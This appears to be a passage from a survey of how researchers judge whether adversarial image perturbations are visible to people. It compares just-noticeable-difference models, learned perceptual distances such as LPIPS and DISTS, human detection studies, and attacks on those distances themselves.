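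A network's threshold for changing its answer can be lower than the human threshold for noticing a change. Inception V3, for example, classified an altered image of a cat as a lynx before people noticed any change. The network's threshold can also be higher, as when Borji made large changes to images and a network's answer stayed the same.

The two thresholds also concern different responses. The human threshold is the point at which someone notices a change, while the threshold in Akan and colleagues' definition is the point at which the model changes its label, without comparing two pictures. The closer human equivalent is the point at which someone calls the cat a different animal.

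Akan and colleagues try to make their pictures look natural by penalising l2 distance and large differences between neighbouring pixels. They evaluate the results using computed scores and distances, not human viewers. On CIFAR-10, their average l2 distance was 0.21, compared with 0.54 for DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest picture with a different label. On ImageNet, DeepFool's average was slightly smaller, at 0.1178 against 0.1185. The machine's JND therefore depends on how the search proceeds and isn't necessarily the smallest change that alters the label.

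On ImageNet, the largest pixel change in each image averaged 0.0002, which is about 0.05 of a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they appear to. Nobody could see a change that small, but saving the image as an 8-bit file would also round it away, so the model would receive the original image.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features*, apply the idea to a network's features, the numbers it computes from the picture before producing its final answer. They look for the largest change to the features that leaves the network's performance nearly intact, whereas Akan and colleagues look for a small change that makes the model fail. They train a second network to predict how much each feature can change, rewarding it for large changes and penalising it when the first network's output shifts.

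Their reason resembles the case against l2 distance in images. Errors with the same mean squared size can ruin a network's accuracy when they fall in one part of its features and barely affect it when they fall in another. At the same overall size of distortion, changes guided by their estimates preserved performance better than random noise did in classifying images, detecting objects and outlining objects. Engineers could use such estimates to store or transmit features with fewer bits.

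However, the estimates describe large changes that a network tolerates, so they aren't a defence against an attacker, who looks for a small change that makes the network fail.

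## Learned perceptual distances

The thresholds in a JND map come from formulas that researchers wrote for particular visual effects, such as masking. A learned perceptual distance instead compares a neural network's responses to two pictures. The idea is that a network trained to recognise objects has to respond to many of the features that people see. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known example, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*.

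### From two pictures to one number

LPIPS runs both pictures through the same network, often AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and records the network's responses at several layers (five for AlexNet). Each layer covers the picture with a grid of positions and produces a list of numbers at each position, one for each channel, or kind of pattern the layer responds to.

The program then normalises each list by dividing it by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares). It subtracts one picture's list from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight for its channel, squares the results and adds them up. Finally, it averages over the positions in each layer and adds the layers together:

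LPIPS = Σ over layers of (1 / N) · Σ (w · (a − b))²

N is the number of positions in the layer, a and b are the normalised responses to the two pictures, and w is the channel's weight. The inner sum covers every position and channel.

Suppose a layer has two channels, each with a weight of 1, and its responses at one position are (3, 4) for the original and (4, 3) for the altered copy. These normalise to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the copy's responses were (6, 8), they would also normalise to (0.6, 0.8), and the position would contribute nothing. LPIPS therefore depends on the relative sizes of the channel responses at each position and ignores their overall strength.

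### Choosing the closer patch

Zhang and colleagues set the weights using human judgements. They cut patches of 64 by 64 pixels from photographs and distorted each one in two ways, for example with noise, blur, small shifts or compression. People saw the original patch with both distorted versions and chose the one closer to the original, taking about three seconds on average. The researchers left the network unchanged and fitted only the channel weights (1,472 for VGG, another classifier) to predict these choices.

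Most of LPIPS's advantage comes from the network's features rather than from fitting weights to human judgments. Across six sets of test patches, unweighted AlexNet features matched people's choices 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for l2 and 63.1% for SSIM. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. On pictures produced by real image-processing software, fitting the weights improved agreement by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the network.

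Choosing which of two patches is closer to the original is a different task from detecting a change. The viewer has to pick one even if both are obviously damaged or both look identical to the original. Multiplying every LPIPS distance by ten wouldn't change any predicted choice, so these data can't determine the distance at which a change becomes visible.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test closer to a detection task. People saw an original patch for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and a distorted patch for one second, then said whether the two patches were the same. They answered "same" for only 27.9% of the distorted patches, so most of the distortions were visible. Measures that did well on this test also tended to do well on the first, with a correlation of 0.928 between the scores. This supports using LPIPS to order pictures by similarity, but it doesn't provide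 a visibility threshold, and none of the patches contained an adversarial perturbation.

Mantiuk (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, tested 34 quality measures against known properties of human vision and found that LPIPS predicts contrast masking, one of the effects that JND models build in by hand. But the measures generally failed to predict contrast constancy, the tendency of clearly visible patterns with the same contrast to look equally strong whether they are coarse or fine.

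A related distance, DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity), is designed to tolerate replacing one sample of a texture with another, such as one patch of grass with a different patch of the same grass. According to *Image Quality Assessment* (2020), which introduced it, DISTS matches people's quality ratings better than LPIPS does, but because of this tolerance its score can be low even when people would detect the change in a side-by-side comparison.

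### Seven attacks, shown for a second each

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi tested LPIPS on adversarial images in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They applied seven attacks, at three budgets each, to photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. One attack limited l-infinity distance and another limited l2 distance. A third altered the wave patterns that JPEG files store, a fourth shifted pixels slightly, and a fifth changed the picture's colours. The last two, PPGD and LPA, were new and limited LPIPS itself.

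Online workers saw the original and the altered picture in random order, with the same timing as in Zhang and colleagues' detection test, and said whether the two pictures were the same or different. Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs, about five per pair, but don't report how many people took part. The table gives the percentage of judgements that were "different".

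| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity (2, 4 and 8 levels) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| l2 (2.4, 4.7 and 9.4 on the 0-to-1 scale) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG wave patterns | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Shifted pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Changed colours | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

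People also answered "different" for 4.1% of the pairs that were identical. The usual l2 budget of 3.0 for ImageNet lies between the small and medium l2 budgets here, so few people would have noticed an l2 attack of that size. That agrees with Sen and colleagues' finding that people noticed two real attacks only at l2 distances above 4. However, the blank screen made changes harder to see by removing the flicker that reveals a change when one picture directly replaces another.

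To compare distances, Laidlaw and colleagues correlated each attack's average LPIPS distance with the share of people who noticed the attack. The correlation was 0.94 for LPIPS computed with AlexNet. They show the correlation for l2 in a bar chart, without a number, but state that it was lower than for LPIPS computed with an untrained network with random weights.

The correlation of 0.94 is good evidence that LPIPS can rank different kinds of attack by visibility, which l2 does less well. But it is a correlation between averages, each based on roughly 130 pairs, so it is weaker evidence about individual pictures. The wide range of budgets also makes a high correlation easier to reach. LPIPS was among the 15 measures that agreed poorly with people's ratings in the *SCOOTER* study, although those raters weren't comparing pictures with their originals.

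### Training a classifier within an LPIPS budget

Laidlaw and colleagues also used LPIPS instead of a pixel distance in adversarial training, and called the method perceptual adversarial training. For each training picture, an attack looks for the altered copy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

classification error − λ · max(0, LPIPS − ε)

The second term is a penalty that is zero while the LPIPS distance stays within the budget ε, and then grows in proportion to the excess. The attack raises λ from 1 to 10 as it proceeds, which increases the penalty for exceeding the budget. The classifier then learns to give the altered copy the correct label.

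LPIPS needs a network to compute distances, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried both AlexNet and the classifier being trained. They tested the resulting classifiers against attacks at the medium budgets in the table above. The column for all five attacks gives the percentage of pictures that a classifier labelled correctly under all of the l-infinity, l2, JPEG, pixel-shifting and colour attacks.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | l2 attack | Shifted pixels | All five attacks | LPA |
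|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity | 81.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| l2 | 75.3% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS from the classifier itself | 72.6% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| LPIPS from AlexNet | 75.7% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

Training with LPIPS more than doubled the accuracy against all five attacks, although none of them was used in training. With AlexNet, it did so without reducing accuracy on unaltered pictures or against l2 attacks, compared with l2 training. Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation is that attacks of similar visibility have similar LPIPS distances but very different pixel distances. A single limit on LPIPS distance can therefore cover all of them, while a limit on pixel distance large enough to do so would be too large to train with.

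Classifiers trained with the method still had almost no defence against LPA at a budget where people noticed the change 27% of the time. The method was also sensitive to the training budget. On CIFAR-10, lowering the LPIPS budget from 0.5 to 0.4 reduced accuracy under the combined attacks from 21.9% to 4.9%. Defending against all invisible changes therefore requires knowing the LPIPS distance at which people start to notice them.

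### Why another feature distance failed

These results seem to conflict with those of Sen and colleagues, who found that a distance between network features fitted people's thresholds worse than pixel distances did. But the two studies measured different things:

| | Sen and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Inception V3, the network under attack | AlexNet, which was not the classifier under attack |
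| Layers | Only the last one before the output, with 2,048 numbers | Five, starting with the first |
| Normalisation | None | Each position scaled to length 1, and each layer adjusted for its size |
| Perturbations | Eight artificial changes and two attacks | Seven attacks |
| Test of a good fit | Every change becomes noticeable at the same distance | More people notice as the distance grows |

The most likely cause is that Sen and colleagues measured distance with the network under attack, whose features the attacks are designed to change. Using Inception V3 instead of AlexNet probably matters less in itself, since Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS did almost as well with another classifier, ResNet-50, as with AlexNet.

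The layer probably matters too. The last layer mainly contains information that helps the network choose a label. A coloured dot on a macaw is easy for people to see but has little bearing on whether the picture shows a macaw, so it may hardly change that layer. Earlier layers respond more directly to local detail. The change to every value mostly lowers the contrast, so normalisation could also help there by removing differences in the overall strength of the responses.

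Sen and colleagues' test was also harder, because the changes in all of their pictures were just noticeable, whereas those in Laidlaw and colleagues' pictures ranged from barely visible to obvious. LPIPS could have a correlation of 0.94 across that range and still give quite different values for two just noticeable changes. Computing LPIPS for the pictures at which Sen and colleagues' participants first noticed a change would show whether it does better than pixel distances there, but neither study did this.

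### Fooling the distance itself

Because a neural network computes the distance, an attacker can target that network as well. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) measured how easy this is on the task of choosing which of two pictures is closer to a reference. They changed each value in the reference by up to 4 levels so that the wrong picture would have the smaller distance.

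The tests used two datasets. Zhang and colleagues' dataset contains distorted patches, and NIGHTS contains larger generated pictures that differ in things like pose, perspective and the number of objects. The table shows how often each distance matched people's judgments before and after the attack.

| Distance | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | Patches | Patches, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
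| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

DreamSim, which combines three large networks, agreed with people most often on NIGHTS. But an attacker could make it choose the wrong picture nearly every time, whereas random guessing would be wrong only half the time.

The other three distances are attempts to make learned distances robust to attack. R-LPIPS is an adversarially trained version of LPIPS. LipSim uses a network whose output can't change by more than its input does, so its robustness to small l2 changes can be proved. Robust CLIP is a version of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, trained to produce nearly the same features for an altered picture as for the original. Croce and colleagues found that this training made CLIP agree better with people even on images that hadn't been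 attacked, although adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

The repair works much better on NIGHTS than on the patches, where agreement under attack is still only 30.2%. This seriously limits its use for judging adversarial images, because the patches test the kind of low-level distortion that makes a perturbation visible, while NIGHTS mostly tests differences in content.

All three repairs also depend on a pixel distance. Robust CLIP, for instance, is trained to ignore changes of up to 4 levels per value, on the assumption that they shouldn't affect similarity. This assumes much less than using l2 to rank every pair of pictures, but it isn't entirely safe. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, only 11% of judgements were "different" with the same limit, but most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed changes of that size.

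Adversarial changes to an image can defeat a filter that relies on a learned distance. Croce and colleagues' filter for pornographic images compares each new picture with labelled examples and copies the label of the nearest one. When DreamSim measured the distance, the filter recognised 95.6% of unsafe pictures, but only 5.4% after an attacker changed each pixel value by up to 8 levels. With a version of robust CLIP, it recognised 92.2% before the attack and 75% after it.

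An attacker who wants to claim that a perturbation is invisible would exploit the opposite error, a low distance for a visible change. LPA and PPGD illustrate the risk. At the same LPIPS budget of 0.5, people noticed LPA three times as often as PPGD. (PPGD may not always have used its whole budget, which would account for some of the gap.)

In October 2026, *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* gave this weakness as a reason not to rely on any single score, and reported nine, including PSNR, LPIPS and DISTS. An attack that exploits a flaw in one measure may do badly on another. But a good result on all nine doesn't show how many people would notice the change.

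### What researchers conclude from a low score

Guo and colleagues list LPIPS among the standard measures of imperceptibility, but researchers disagree about how low the LPIPS distance must be for a change to count as imperceptible. *T-MLA* (2025), which describes an attack on image compression, sets the visibility threshold at 0.01 and concludes that its perturbations are invisible because they average 0.0028. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) treats images as similar below 0.2 and clearly different above 0.3. It credits these limits to Zhang and colleagues, but their paper doesn't set any.

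Papers can also reach opposite conclusions at the same LPIPS score. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (August 2026) calls an attack "reasonably imperceptible" at an LPIPS of about 0.24. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, has an average LPIPS of 0.24 at a budget of 16/255. It declines to call its perturbations imperceptible at any budget, including 8/255, where the average is 0.09.

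"LPIPS" refers to several calculations. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the fitted weights and take the square root of the sum, so a distance of 0.5 in their study corresponds to 0.25 in the unweighted version of the formula above. They also found that distances from AlexNet were about twice as large as those from ResNet-50. Their detection rates therefore can't be used to interpret an LPIPS score from another paper unless both papers used the same network, weights and formula.

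Some recent papers are more careful. Shirian and colleagues found in October 2026 that capping the largest pixel changes lowered LPIPS and DISTS in selected ImageNet tests, and they claimed only that measured distortion was lower. They also checked that the improvement held for images on which both versions of the attack succeeded, since otherwise it might only have reflected a change in which images were compared.

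*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (November 2026) measures image quality with LPIPS, DISTS and five other comparisons with the original image. It also warns that these scores mean something different for one competing attack, which generates a new picture from a category name instead of editing the original. For that attack, a high distance doesn't mean that the picture looks damaged.
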